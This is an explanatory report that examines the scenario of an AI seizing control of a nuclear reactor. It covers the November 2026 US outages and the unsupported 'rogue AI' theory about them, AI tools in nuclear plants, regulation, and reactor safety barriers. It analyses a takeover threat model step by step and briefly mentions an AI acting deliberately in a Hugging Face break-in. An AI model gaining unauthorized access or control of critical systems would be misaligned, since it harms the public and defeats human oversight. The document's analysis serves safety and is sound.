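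The first of these errors can be enormous. Suppose that a quarter of intruders are experts, who get past any given step nine times in ten, and the rest are amateurs, who get past it one time in ten. Across all intruders, the average chance at each step is 30%, and multiplying that across six steps again gives 0.07%. The true chance of getting through all six is about 13%. The multiplication is wrong because it uses 30% for every step. Most amateurs fail at the first step, so three-quarters of the intruders who reach the second are experts, and the average chance there is 70%.

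This example exaggerates the problem for the nuclear story, because the same skill doesn't help with every step. Expertise with computers would help an intruder get in and reach the controls, but it would help much less with breaking open a containment building, and it would hardly affect whether a government chose war.

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested the last of the errors, the missing routes, in 1978. They used fault trees, branching diagrams that engineers draw to list the ways a system can fail and that nuclear safety analysts had recently made famous. Participants saw a tree of reasons why a car might not start and estimated how often each branch would be the cause. Those who saw the full tree attributed about 8% of failures to "all other problems". Others saw a tree with several major branches missing. Their share for "all other problems" should have risen to about 47%, but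 it rose only to 14%, and experienced mechanics did little better.

If each of the three versions of the nuclear story had a chance of 0.07%, the total would be about 0.2%. The meaning of the figure also depends on whether it covers a single attempt, a year or a century. With a hundred independent attempts at 0.07% each, the chance that at least one succeeds would be about 7%. Real attempts wouldn't be independent, though, because plant owners would respond to the early ones. Multiplying the estimates is still useful if each one takes the earlier steps as given. People also have to name the step they are unsure about.

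### Looking for someone behind it

People readily see intentions in things that move or go wrong. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short animation in which two triangles and a circle moved around a rectangle. Only one student described it in purely geometric terms. Nearly all the others described living beings, usually people, who chased, fought or hid from one another.

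Bad outcomes seem to make people more likely to see a mind behind what happened. In experiments that Carey Morewedge published in 2009, people played a game about dividing money without knowing whether their partner was a person or a computer. They were more likely to think it was a person when the offer was unfair. Adam Waytz and colleagues found in 2010 that people whose computers often malfunctioned were more likely to say that the machine seemed to have a mind of its own.

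A story with a villain is easier to follow than one with a dozen small faults. An AI is a tempting villain because agents do choose actions in pursuit of a goal, so the suspicion that one acted deliberately is sometimes right, as it was at Hugging Face. But an investigator has to treat this as one possible explanation among several, and the public often hears it before the investigation has finished.

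### The outages of November 2026

Several large American computer systems failed within six days in November 2026. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, had to halt departures across the country. Outlook India reported the first four causes in this table. Tucker and Toropin (2026) reported the last, at the National Security Agency (NSA), in *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down* for the Associated Press.

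| Began | System | What failed | Early explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft 365 | Outlook, Teams and other services | Software defect, increased traffic and reduced server capacity |
| 13 November | FAA | Radar feeds and radio communications, followed by a nationwide ground stop of nearly five hours | Router installation in Arkansas that overloaded a network |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Transactions, including those with other banks | Software bug |
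| 16 November | United Airlines | Departures, for about 100 minutes | Problem with a system that calculates an aircraft's weight |
| 17 November | NSA | Internal network for classified information | Scheduled maintenance |

Customers of Bank of America, Wells Fargo and US Bank also reported delays, but on transactions that involved Chase. The failure was therefore largely at Chase, even though several banks appeared to be failing.

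On the evening of 16 November, Markwayne Mullin, the US Secretary of Homeland Security, discussed the outages with Sean Hannity on Fox News. He said CISA, the cybersecurity agency in his department, had seen no sign of an attack and regarded the incidents as "all individually unrelated". But he added that he didn't always believe in coincidences, according to IBTimes UK's *Markwayne Mullin Cites 'Guy That's Very Smart With Tech' on AI Theory* (2026). He then passed on a theory from someone in the technology industry. He refused to name the person but said it wasn't Elon Musk.

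The man believed the cause was "the SI". *Homeland Security chief floats AI as the cause of outages* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. In the theory Mullin relayed, organisations were installing programs that write code and repair themselves, but each repair changed something else, and older systems couldn't keep up. Mullin said this "kind of makes sense to me". He did not identify any such program or give evidence that one had been running in the systems that failed.

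He found the theory plausible because he was "98%" certain there had been no cyberattack, a figure he didn't explain. But ruling out an attack leaves all the ordinary faults that bring down computers every week, and AI is only one more candidate. Officials also used the term "super intelligence" for any AI, and a viewer who didn't know that could easily imagine a mastermind.

Mullin was more careful the next day. The Daily Beast's *Trump Goon Cornered on Spate of Major Outages* reports that he told the business channel CNBC that the FAA's problem came from old copper wiring and was completely separate from the companies' failures. This time, he said his contact's point was that today's computers can't keep up with the programs people put on them. A presenter wondered whether Iran, with which the US was at war, might have attacked and kept quiet about it. Mullin again said he was 98% certain,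 and added that it would be great to have somebody to blame because the US could "punch them back". An unexplained failure gives a government nobody to punish, which is one reason a mistaken belief in an attacker could be dangerous during a war.

#### What the headlines did to the theory

Fox News' *Mullin urges Americans to 'breathe' amid tech disruptions* (2026) presented the interview with Mullin as reassurance and didn't mention AI in its title. Vasile's *Mullin* (2026), a report for an aviation website, said in its headline that the failures "may be linked to AI". Hindustan Times' *Homeland Security chief says AI likely caused recent spate of outages* (2026) presented a theory Mullin had relayed as if it were his own judgement of what was likely.

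Lichtenberg's Fortune article had three titles. The one for search engines said that Mullin "floats AI as the cause". The one for social media said the White House was starting to admit that AI was "breaking the internet". The headline on the page said that readers' bank accounts and airline tickets were "under attack from rogue AI", which reversed Mullin's main point, since he had been nearly certain that there was no attack. The article was much better than its headline. Lichtenberg reported that the FAA, Microsoft and Chase had all given other explanations, and he thought Mullin's description sounded more like those than like a rogue superintelligence.

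IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) linked the outages to the Hugging Face break-in and to a warning from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that swarms of AI agents might one day take over the internet. The article also said that officials and companies had reported no evidence of malicious AI activity in the outages, but anyone who read only the headline would have missed this.

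Others suspected SMART, an AI tool whose expansion the FAA had announced on 10 November, three days before the ground stop. Townhall's *Markwayne Mullin Addresses Fears of a Cyberattack* (2026) cited this timing as a reason to find the theory "especially convincing". According to Outlook India, SMART combines about 200 streams of data to help specialists make recommendations to human operators. Government officials and the tool's developer said SMART had not caused the failure. They had an interest in saying so, but the later findings support them.

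#### What investigators found

FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* describes the preliminary explanation that FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford gave Congress on 1 December. On 21 October, a technician from L3Harris, the contractor that runs the FAA's communications network, tried and failed to install a router in El Dorado, Arkansas. He came back on 13 November, unaware that the fibre-optic line he was connecting had a fault. The router couldn't configure itself properly, but he forced the installation through. This flooded a backup copper line with messages, and the flood spread until it disrupted communications and data at air traffic control centres.

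The companies disagree about who was to blame. L3Harris said two types of router were incompatible and that a recent switch from copper to fibre had made the problem worse (Hanson, 2026, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*). Cisco, which made one of the two types, said L3Harris had put routers with a certain feature in the wrong part of the network, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop*. The owner of Juniper, the other manufacturer, said its device had worked as configured. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy asked his department's inspector general to investigate L3Harris. The analysis may change, but none of these accounts involves an AI. The Wall Street Journal also reports that a router upgrade by L3Harris's predecessor disrupted American air traffic in November 2009, long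 before any program could have rewritten the FAA's software by itself.

Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), dated 20 November, attributes the Outlook outage to a hidden defect in the servers that direct traffic to its email service. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) reports that Microsoft introduced the defect in July and that its tests missed it because they used older hardware and different traffic. On 12 November, about 14% of capacity was offline, traffic from Teams had moved onto the same servers, and North America was reaching its daily peak. Servers began to freeze. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) reports that the system automatically sent their work to other servers, which then froze too, and that a mechanism meant to contain such failures didn't work. This was the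 kind of ripple effect Mullin's contact described, but it began with an ordinary bug introduced by a human organisation. El Cronista reports that Microsoft ruled out a cyberattack and the use of AI tools.

Less is public about the other companies. Lichtenberg reports that an FBI official traced the Chase outage to software the bank had released earlier that day. United said it saw no sign of a security incident. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, told Lichtenberg he doubted that the companies were being fully candid and said he shared the intuition of Mullin's contact. His suspicion isn't unreasonable, since Microsoft sells AI products and has a reason to avoid blaming one. But it would need support from logs or other records to count as evidence about any particular outage.

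#### A rogue AI or a rushed change

The claim that a rogue AI caused the November outages is different from the claim that hasty AI-written changes broke old systems, although both lead to headlines about AI. A rogue AI would have had to enter or alter these systems without permission. Investigators could look for unexplained logins and commands, and the AI's developer might have its own records of the activity. The public accounts of the outages contain no such evidence.

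In the other case, people ask an AI to write or repair some code, install the result without enough testing, and an old system fails. Nobody loses control of the AI, and the failure doesn't require it to have goals of its own. Better testing, gradual releases and a quick way to undo a change would help, as they would if a programmer had written the same code. Mullin's contact proposed a similar scenario, but the headlines about "rogue AI" replaced it with a more frightening claim that has less support.

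There is no published evidence that AI-written code caused any of the five outages either, but it is harder to rule out, because a "software bug" could be in code written by a person or an AI. The faulty line and the forced installation explain the ground stop without this theory, and Microsoft has denied that AI-written code caused its outage. The least is known about the Chase and United outages, which leaves more room for suspicion, but a lack of information isn't a reason to believe the theory.

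AI may have contributed indirectly to the NSA outage. The NSA mentioned only "scheduled routine maintenance". But Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the network failed after staff installed a patch for serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and some systems didn't restart properly. AI tools had helped researchers exploit those flaws, according to The Indian Express' *US security communications network goes down, ‘code orange’ issued*. Tucker and Toropin quote Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, on the wider problem. He said AI finds weaknesses in huge numbers of systems so quickly that organisations feel they must fix them all at once, and older systems can't take the strain.

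On this account, people used AI to find real flaws, other people hurried to repair them, and a repair took down the network. This doesn't fit every outage, since the FAA's router was part of a long replacement programme and Microsoft's defect dated from July. But it could apply to power stations and waterworks, which already take longer than offices to install updates. If AI speeds up the discovery of flaws, their operators will more often have to choose between leaving a known weakness open and installing a repair before testing it properly.

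## What AI is allowed to do in nuclear plants

The simplest way for an AI to gain control of a reactor would be for the plant's owner to hand it over. The first two steps of the feared takeover, access and command, would then be management decisions. American plants adopted AI quickly in 2026. According to an October report in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026), nearly all of the country's 94 reactors had the chance to adopt AI that year, and most did.

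Most of what the plants have bought is software for finding and writing documents. The headline of ITHome's Chinese article about the same report, *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入 AI* (roughly "US nuclear reactors begin connecting to AI one after another"), makes it sound as if an AI is wired to a reactor.

### Software for paperwork

Nuclear plants produce a lot of paperwork. Staff have to show the regulator that they are following the rules, and they record how they dealt with every possible problem, down to a crack in the pavement. Many of the people who remember those problems are retiring.

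Atomic Canyon, a Californian start-up, launched the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) in August 2026 with three industry bodies. The company first trained its models on public records from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a collection ITHome puts at 53 million pages. NIVA combines these models with the industry's private operating records and repair procedures, according to Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool*. Nuclear Engineering International reports that a worker types a question and the software searches the plant's private servers for an answer. NIVA has assistants for technical knowledge and past operating experience, and a third, for troubleshooting, is in development. The six-month pilot included Constellation Energy, which runs 21 reactors.

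Atomic Canyon installed an AI system at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant on the California coast. The Markup's *For the First Time, Artificial Intelligence is Being Used* (2025) reported that the plant would use it to help comply with regulations, and that some lawmakers wanted more guardrails for later uses.

Nuclearn, a competitor, says it has more than 65 US partners. Its co-founder Jerrold Vincent says "ChatGPT for nuclear" isn't a bad way to think of its products. They search old records, help staff file paperwork with the government, and sort defect reports by severity and by who should handle them. One partner, NuScale, is still developing its small reactors and expects its engineers to spend up to 80% less time searching for information, according to Nuclear Engineering International (2026). Nuclearn is also adding AI to operator training simulators, according to Halldale's *AI Comes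 to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators* (2026). Other companies and research groups work on inspection software that marks places in camera images or ultrasonic readings where a person should look for damage.

All of these tools read information and produce text, labels or images for staff. Some may save a draft or a category in an office database. None of the companies describes a way for the tools to send commands to the plant control system, which keeps the reactor running normally, or to the separate reactor protection system, which shuts it down. IEEE Spectrum reported that the Nuclearn and NIVA models "report to humans and don't go anywhere near power plant operations". Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, told the magazine that you don't want a machine making decisions that could affect operations. These accounts come mostly from the sellers, and a plant's network engineers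 could better confirm them. Still, a company trying to impress investors would have little reason to hide a connection to the reactor.

A wrong answer from an AI can still affect the machinery if a person acts on it. For example, a mechanic might ask how far to tighten a bolt and get the figure for a different model of pump. The mechanic could catch the error by opening the original record, or a colleague could catch it by checking the work. Robert Austin of the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), one of the bodies behind NIVA, presented the pilot at an NRC symposium in March 2026. His slides, *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (Austin, 2026), carried a warning that every screenshot was "unverified output".

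Using AI to sort defect reports may be riskier than using it to answer questions. A mechanic can doubt an odd answer, but if the software ranks an urgent defect as trivial, the person who needed to see it may never know it existed. A plant can guard against this by having staff read a sample of the reports the software ranked lowest.

### From advice to control

An owner could give an AI more authority in stages. The table shows how far known projects have got.

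| Stage | What the AI does | Who acts on the plant | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Finds records and drafts text | Staff | NIVA and Nuclearn, in use at plants |
| Diagnosis | Reads sensor data and identifies likely faults | Staff | PRO-AID, under development; prediction models at the PUR-1 research reactor |
| Recommendation | Proposes an action to the operators | Operators, if they agree | NuHF-Claw, in a simulator |
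| Automatic adjustment | Changes power or flow within fixed limits | The AI, under supervision | A rod-control model, in simulators |
| Unattended operation | Runs the reactor with nobody at the controls | The AI | PROMETHEUS, a planned demonstration |

PRO-AID, a tool from the US government's Argonne National Laboratory, monitors a plant's readings and uses a language model to explain to staff what seems to be wrong. Its name stands for Parameter-Free Reasoning Operator for Automated Identification and Diagnosis, according to Tom's Hardware's *Government-funded AI tool developed to help monitor and manage nuclear reactors*. Slashdot reported that no commercial plant had installed it as of April 2025. Richard Vilim, a senior engineer at Argonne, said that if a machine took over some of the simpler work, a plant wouldn't need to replace everyone who retired. He also expected companies to monitor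 several plants from one place, as owners of gas-fired plants already do.

Engineers at Purdue University in Indiana have trained models on data from the university's reactor, PUR-1, to predict how it will behave. Licensed operators continue to run the reactor. PUR-1 has fully digital controls and produces about 10 kilowatts of heat, compared with roughly three million kilowatts in a large power reactor.

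The next stage is advice on what to do. *NuHF-Claw* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI assistant for control-room operators, tested on a simulator of a Chinese gas-cooled reactor. The assistant uses 33 plant measurements to identify what has gone wrong, then finds the relevant steps in the emergency procedures and where they appear on the operator's screens. One program simulates the operator to estimate how long a step will take and whether the displays might be confusing. Another estimates the chance of human error. If the estimated risk passes a threshold, the software can only suggest an action, which a person must approve.

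Requiring a person to approve an AI's recommendations is a real barrier only if the person sometimes refuses. An operator who has accepted 500 good recommendations may approve the next one without thinking about it. Xiao and colleagues recognise that automation doesn't eliminate human error, because it moves people into a supervisory role where they make different mistakes.

Conventional controllers have automatically moved control rods and regulated water flow for decades. Engineers write the rules for those controllers and can work out in advance what they will do. A neural network instead learns its behaviour from examples, which makes it harder to prove what it will do in conditions the examples didn't include.

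### A language model that moves control rods

The most direct test of AI control so far took place entirely in simulation. In December 2025, Lee, Roy and colleagues trained a language model to change a reactor's power (*Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*). The model had 360 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, which is tiny by the standards of a modern chatbot.

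The researchers used KOMODO, an open-source simulator of a pressurised-water reactor, the most common type of power reactor. Control rods in such a reactor absorb neutrons, so inserting them slows the chain reaction and lowers the power. The simulated rods moved in two groups, called banks. Each training example contained eight numbers: the starting power, the target power and six settings for the banks' positions, timing and speed.

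Lee and colleagues trained the model in two phases. First it saw only the rod settings and learned what a valid command looks like. Then it learned which commands produce which changes in power. When they skipped the first phase, the model almost never succeeded.

The researchers tested each version of the model on 2,000 new cases. In each case, the model issued one command, the simulator carried it out, and the researchers compared the final power with the target. The command didn't have to match the training examples, since different rod movements can produce the same power.

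| Measure | Trained on 1,000 examples | Trained on 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Final power within 1% of target | 6.0% of runs | 92.0% of runs |
| Average error in power | 10.05% | 0.61% |

The larger training set greatly improved the results. The best model came within 5% of the target in 97.4% of runs and never missed by more than 10%. After some adaptation, it also succeeded more than 94% of the time in PyRK, a simpler simulator.

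These scores would be excellent for a chatbot, but a reactor operator would look at the failures. The best model missed the power target by more than 1% in about 160 of its 2,000 runs, and by more than 5% in about 52. It never missed by more than 10%, which is encouraging, but by a standard statistical rule, the true rate of such misses could still be as high as 3 in 2,000. At that rate, a reactor that changed its power once a day would have one about every two years. This is an upper limit, not an estimate, and missing a power target is still a long way from melting the fuel.

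The test was also easier than controlling a real plant. Every run began with the rods in the same positions and the reactor in a normal state. The model couldn't correct its commands partway through a run, as an ordinary controller does. Lee and colleagues say that their results don't cover abnormal conditions, faulty sensors or the uncertainty in the model's commands. They present the model as a possible component inside a system with other checks, "not as a stand-alone safety solution".

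Lee and colleagues draw too strong a conclusion from one result. The model used a single bank of rods in about 95% of runs, although the training examples were more varied, and they take this as a sign that it had found the most reliable strategy. But it used bank 2 alone in 76% of runs, and bank 2 started near the middle of its range, while bank 1 always started at the end of its range and could move only one way. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the starting positions influenced what the model learned, so the pattern may have more to do with the set-up than with any discovery about safety.

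### Who should run the reactor

Some US officials want to go much further. At a December 2025 symposium of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear agency, Rian Bahran of the US Department of Energy described AI systems that would help design, license and run reactors. One of his slides put human intervention "during normal operations" at less than 5%, according to 404 Media's *Atoms for Algorithms*.

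It's hard to know what that figure would mean in a control room. If it refers to control actions, 5% could be close to present practice, because operators may go for hours without touching a control when a conventional reactor runs steadily at full power. Having a crew there for only 5% of the time would be a radical change. Bahran's spoken description was more modest than the slide. He said the software would interpret data, detect problems early and "recommend preemptive actions", which is the third stage in the table.

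His department does have a project for the last stage. Idaho National Laboratory is working with the chip company NVIDIA on PROMETHEUS, a planned demonstration of an autonomous reactor driven by AI. POWER magazine's *INL Enlists NVIDIA on 'PROMETHEUS' AI Effort to Halve Nuclear Deployment Timelines* describes it as the first of its kind. More broadly, the department aims to build plants at least twice as fast and cut operating costs by more than half, although its plans refer to keeping people "in the loop".

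Cost matters most for microreactors, which might produce a few megawatts for a mine or a military base. They can't spread the wages of a full control-room crew over a thousand megawatts, as a large plant can, so several developers plan remote monitoring or autonomous operation. Westinghouse, for example, advertises autonomous operation for eVinci, its planned microreactor. A reactor described as autonomous may not use AI, since fixed rules written by engineers could also raise and lower its power or shut it down.

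Many people in the nuclear industry want humans to keep making the decisions. Zhao, a specialist interviewed in Washington Examiner's *Nuclear is being deployed to support AI*, said that AI should support human decisions and that the industry won't let it "take control" of reactors. Katya Le Blanc, a scientist at Idaho National Laboratory, saw AI in some parts of plant operations as a "natural progression", according to American Nuclear Society's *Article considers incorporation of AI into nuclear power plant operations* (2025). In Reuters Events' *AI gains ground in nuclear industry*, Craig Primer, also at Idaho, called for limits on what AI may manage by itself and said humans should make any decision that could have serious consequences. The article said the AI systems would have no part in safety-related functions.

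Heidy Khlaaf, head AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, called Bahran's 5% figure "unheard of" by the standards of other safety-critical systems. Sofia Guerra, a nuclear safety specialist who watched Bahran's talk in Vienna, worried that small AI mistakes could cascade and that people could lose the knowledge they need to step in.

Guerra's second worry is the stronger objection to unattended operation, because it applies even if the AI works well. A crew that intervenes only when something unusual happens has to handle the hardest situations with little practice. Regular simulator training would help, as it does for airline pilots, but it would use some of the staff time the AI was supposed to save.

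The case for more automation is that people make mistakes too, especially when they are tired or have too many screens to watch. This argument is most persuasive for diagnosis, where a false alarm wastes some time but a correct warning could prevent damage. There is much less evidence for replacing the operators, since the AI rod-control results come from simulators and PROMETHEUS is still a plan.

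### What regulators require

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission mostly regulates AI in plants through rules that are older than the technology. At existing plants, only licensed operators may manipulate the controls that directly affect a reactor's power, and one of them has to be at the controls whenever the reactor is running. The rules allow conventional automation under the operators' supervision.

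Before changing a plant, its owner must also check whether the change could make an accident noticeably more likely or more severe. If it could, the owner needs the NRC's approval first. A program that searches documents on an office computer would normally pass this check. An owner who wanted a neural network to move control rods would have to explain, among other things, how the network behaves when a sensor fails, a question Lee and colleagues leave open.

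The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set out four levels of AI use in its 2023 strategy, from software that assists human decisions to machines that decide without human intervention. It expected to look more closely at systems with more autonomy. In a non-binding 2024 paper, the NRC and the British and Canadian regulators similarly advised developers to consider both how much autonomy an AI has and what would happen if it failed. The NRC has also been looking for gaps in its existing rules, according to *Nuclear Power for AI, AI for Nuclear Power* in Communications of the ACM.

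The NRC is preparing a new AI strategy, but it mainly concerns AI in the agency's own offices, according to FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes*. Caroline Carusone, the agency's chief AI officer, said success would mean that inspectors spend less time on administration, not that the NRC had installed five more tools.

Staffing rules could loosen for new designs. Part 53, the NRC's new framework for commercial reactors, gives applicants more freedom to propose how to staff a plant. In July 2026 the NRC also proposed a 553-page revision of its licensing rules, which should offer more options for microreactors. NRC chairman Ho Nieh said the proposal would remove "unnecessary conservatism", according to POWER magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. Neither change authorizes an AI to run a reactor, but a developer of an autonomous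 microreactor would probably find it easier to apply for a license.

The IAEA doesn't license reactors, and its safety standards bind only the countries that adopt them. Its design standard calls for rigorous development and testing of computers in systems important to safety, and for assessment by experts independent of the designers and suppliers. Its publications on AI are advisory. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, is enthusiastic and called nuclear power and AI a "structural alliance" at the Vienna symposium. VCDNP's *Past Present and Future Applications of AI in the Nuclear Sector* (2025), from a non-proliferation centre in Vienna, is more cautious. It recommends developing new ways to test and certify AI, and keeping humans ultimately responsible for what the machines do.

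### Mistakes in safety documents

An AI can make a reactor less safe without access to the control room. Companies already use language models to draft the documents meant to persuade a regulator to license a plant. An error in one of these documents could weaken the plant's safety systems, which have to stop the damage in the fourth step of the story.

Suppose a draft states that a valve closes in five seconds when it actually takes fifteen, and engineers use the wrong figure to decide how much emergency cooling the reactor needs. The plant could run for decades without any sign of the mistake, which would matter only if a pipe broke and the valve had to close.

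In March 2026 the Department of Energy announced that a team had used AI to turn an existing safety analysis into a 208-page licence application in one day. This work normally takes people four to six weeks, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI*. A tool from Microsoft and Idaho National Laboratory also generates engineering and safety reports for applications, according to the Department. TerraPower, which is building a reactor called Natrium in Wyoming, uses AI to check its designs and help with permits, according to its founder, Bill Gates.

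In *Fission for Algorithms*, Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) argue that people who want AI to write licensing documents misunderstand what licensing is for. The documents exist because the people responsible for a dangerous plant have to understand its risks and show that they can control them. Engineers find hazards and weigh alternatives while working out how to explain why the design is safe. If a model writes the explanation, the company may have a convincing document but understand its own plant less well. Guerra and Khlaaf also warn that even a very small mistake can have catastrophic consequences.

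The developers reply that an expert reviews every draft. Jackson Harter, a scientist at Idaho National Laboratory who worked on the models the NRC uses to evaluate Natrium, says AI can get you 70% to 90% of the way. "Ultimately, you are responsible," he says in Cowboy State Daily's *Is AI Safe Enough To Develop Nuclear Power?* (2026). He thinks spending less time on routine drafting leaves more time for developing and testing safety measures. Nicholas Buggs, an NRC technology official, says the agency's own experts always check what AI produces.

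Small errors can be dangerous, as Guerra and Khlaaf say, but most won't lead to a disaster, because plants have several layers of protection and regulators examine the important calculations. Human authors also leave things out. Guerra and Khlaaf note that a pioneering 1975 study of reactor accidents overlooked causes such as earthquakes and ageing equipment. A fair test would count the serious errors that remain after review in both AI-assisted applications and ordinary ones.

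Their argument about understanding is harder to answer, though it applies to some uses more than others. In the one-day experiment, people had already done the safety analysis and the AI put it into another form. A University of Wyoming project that models heat in nuclear fuel also limits the AI to moving data between established programs and catching common errors. A model that writes the safety analysis takes over much more of the thinking.

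Expert review is a good safeguard if the experts have enough time and don't rely on the same tool. The 10% to 30% that the AI gets wrong or leaves out isn't marked, and reviewers can easily skim fluent text. If the company and the regulator both used the same model to look for mistakes, it could miss the same mistake twice. Deadlines make this worse. Guerra and Khlaaf think the AI industry's demand for electricity is already pushing regulators to approve reactors faster, and the Department of Energy wants to halve the time it takes to deploy them. Harter hopes the time AI saves on formatting and drafting will go to the difficult calculations. But if the deadline shrinks by as much as the drafting time, reviewers will have no more time than before, and they will know the text less well because they didn't write it.

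## What it takes to melt a reactor core

Even if an AI controlled a plant's everyday equipment, several other things would have to fail before the core melted. Fuel melts only if it goes without enough cooling for too long, usually hours, and plants have separate systems to prevent that. The fourth step of the story requires those systems to fail.

A power reactor can't explode like an atomic bomb. Uranium for weapons is typically about 90% uranium-235, the type of uranium atom that splits most easily, and a chain reaction can spread through it in about a millionth of a second. The fuel in most power reactors starts at 3% to 5%. Fuel this dilute can sustain a chain reaction only if water or graphite slows the neutrons, the particles that split the atoms. The reaction is then so much slower that heat would break the core apart before more than a tiny fraction of the uranium had split.

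A reactor accident can cause explosions, though they are far smaller than the blast of a nuclear weapon. A steam explosion burst the reactor at Chernobyl, and hydrogen explosions wrecked buildings at Fukushima. These explosions scattered radioactive material.

### Heat after a reactor trip

A reactor trip, or scram, is the rapid shutdown of the chain reaction. In a pressurised-water reactor, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core. If the current stops, the rods fall in within a few seconds, so a power cut shuts the reactor down.

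But the fuel stays hot because split uranium atoms leave radioactive fragments, which give off heat for years as they decay. Nobody can switch off this decay heat. According to the US Department of Energy handbook *Reactor Operation Summary* (1993), about 7% of the energy from an average split atom comes out some time after the split.

Engineers can estimate it with a simple formula:

P/P₀ = 0.066 × [t^−0.2 − (t + T)^−0.2]

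P is the decay heat and P₀ is the reactor's power before the trip. The time since the trip is t, and T is how long the reactor had been running, both in seconds. Suppose a large reactor produces 3,000 megawatts (MW) of heat, enough for about 1,000 MW of electricity, and has run at full power for a year, or about 31.5 million seconds. An hour after the trip, t is 3,600, and the formula gives

0.066 × (0.194 − 0.032) = 0.0107

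which is about 1.1% of full power, or 32 MW.

| Time after the trip | Share of full power | Decay heat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 6.4% | about 190 MW |
| 1 hour | 1.1% | about 32 MW |
| 1 day | 0.47% | about 14 MW |
| 1 week | 0.25% | about 8 MW |

Even 32 MW can boil away about 50 tonnes of water an hour, so pumps must keep replacing the water or carrying its heat elsewhere. The heat falls quickly at first and then more slowly. A crew that loses cooling a day after the trip therefore has much more time to restore it than one that loses it in the first hour.

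The constant 0.066 is reasonable but not exact. Argonne National Laboratory notes that published versions of the formula use different constants, and doubts that the papers usually cited for it, by the physicists Katharine Way and Eugene Wigner, contain it. Some textbooks use 0.0622, which would lower every figure in the table by about 6%. The formula works best between about ten seconds and 100 days after a trip, so the figure for one second is rough. The formula agrees with Touran (2011), a nuclear engineer who puts decay heat at 6% to 7% of full power immediately after shutdown and below 1% within a day. Some published figures for one hour after shutdown are as high as 1.5%, or 45 MW, so the formula may be somewhat low there. With any of these figures, a large reactor still needs powerful cooling after the chain reaction stops.

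### The barriers

The plant control system is the first barrier. It adjusts power, pressure and water flow, and corrects most small disturbances before they matter.

If it fails to, the reactor protection system, which has its own sensors, trips the reactor. Commonly, four sensors take the same measurement, and the system trips the reactor if any two readings pass a safety limit. A single broken sensor could shut the plant down unnecessarily if one reading were enough, or block a needed trip if all four had to agree.

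Emergency cooling takes over if a pipe breaks or the normal flow of water stops. It consists of extra pumps, pipes and water tanks, in at least two sets in case one fails. If the outside grid fails, diesel generators start within seconds to power the pumps, while batteries run the instruments and some valves for a few hours. Since Fukushima, American plants have also kept portable pumps and generators that workers connect by hand, and depots in Memphis and Phoenix can send more.

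Containment is a thick shell of steel and concrete around the reactor. It matters most for the fifth step, because it can keep radioactivity inside after a meltdown but can't prevent one. The operators are the last barrier, although they are involved from the start. They can trip the reactor themselves, open valves by hand and improvise when equipment fails.

Some of the electronics are analogue and some are digital. Analogue equipment compares electrical signals in fixed circuits, so it has no software for an intruder to change. *An Effect-Centric Approach to Assessing the Risks of Cyber Attacks* (Choi, Gallagher and Harry, 2020) describes many older plants in Japan, Europe and the United States whose owners had made the control systems digital but kept analogue equipment for the reactor protection system and for starting the emergency systems. The Oconee plant in South Carolina was an exception,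 with digital components in some safety functions. Newer reactors used only digital electronics for control and safety. The emergency pumps, diesel engines and concrete walls are ordinary machines and structures, but the machines usually need an electronic signal to start.

Designers want these systems to be independent, so that a fault or command in one can't disable another. They give safety systems their own sensors, cables, rooms and power supplies, and usually let data pass from a safety system to the control system but not back. They also want diversity, which means doing the same job in different ways. Four identical digital channels protect against a broken part, but an analogue backup also protects against a mistake in the software.

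In 2009 the British, Finnish and French regulators jointly objected to the EPR, a large European reactor, because its control and safety systems had too many connections between them. To satisfy the British regulator, the designers added a backup safety system that doesn't use computers to the British version.

### What the plant control system can do alone

Someone who took over only the plant control system could stop pumps, close valves and move control rods. If this pushed the temperature, pressure or power past a limit, the protection system would shut down the reactor. The owner would lose the plant's output, perhaps for days. Bad commands could also damage expensive machines, such as a pump or the turbine, and keep the plant out of service for months.

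Two accidental faults led to reactor shutdowns but did not damage the reactors. At Browns Ferry in Alabama in August 2006, excessive traffic on the control network caused two pumps that move water through the core to fail, and operators shut the reactor down by hand, according to Horner (2018) in *SCADA Fusion With Commercial Fission*. At Hatch in Georgia in March 2008, a software update on an office computer reset data on the control network. The plant's safety equipment treated the reset as a loss of cooling water and shut down a working reactor for 48 hours. Horner reports that the owner spent $5 million on replacement electricity.

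Choi and colleagues think that events like these gave the US nuclear industry "false confidence" that a cyberattack could interrupt power generation but not damage a core. They argue that someone could combine a fault like the one at Browns Ferry with other attacks that prevent an automatic shutdown. This is a fair objection to using accidents as proof of safety. The two shutdowns show what one control fault is likely to do by itself, but they show little about an attack that deliberately targets several systems. Still, the combined attack would have to defeat other equipment, and at many plants some of that equipment has no software.

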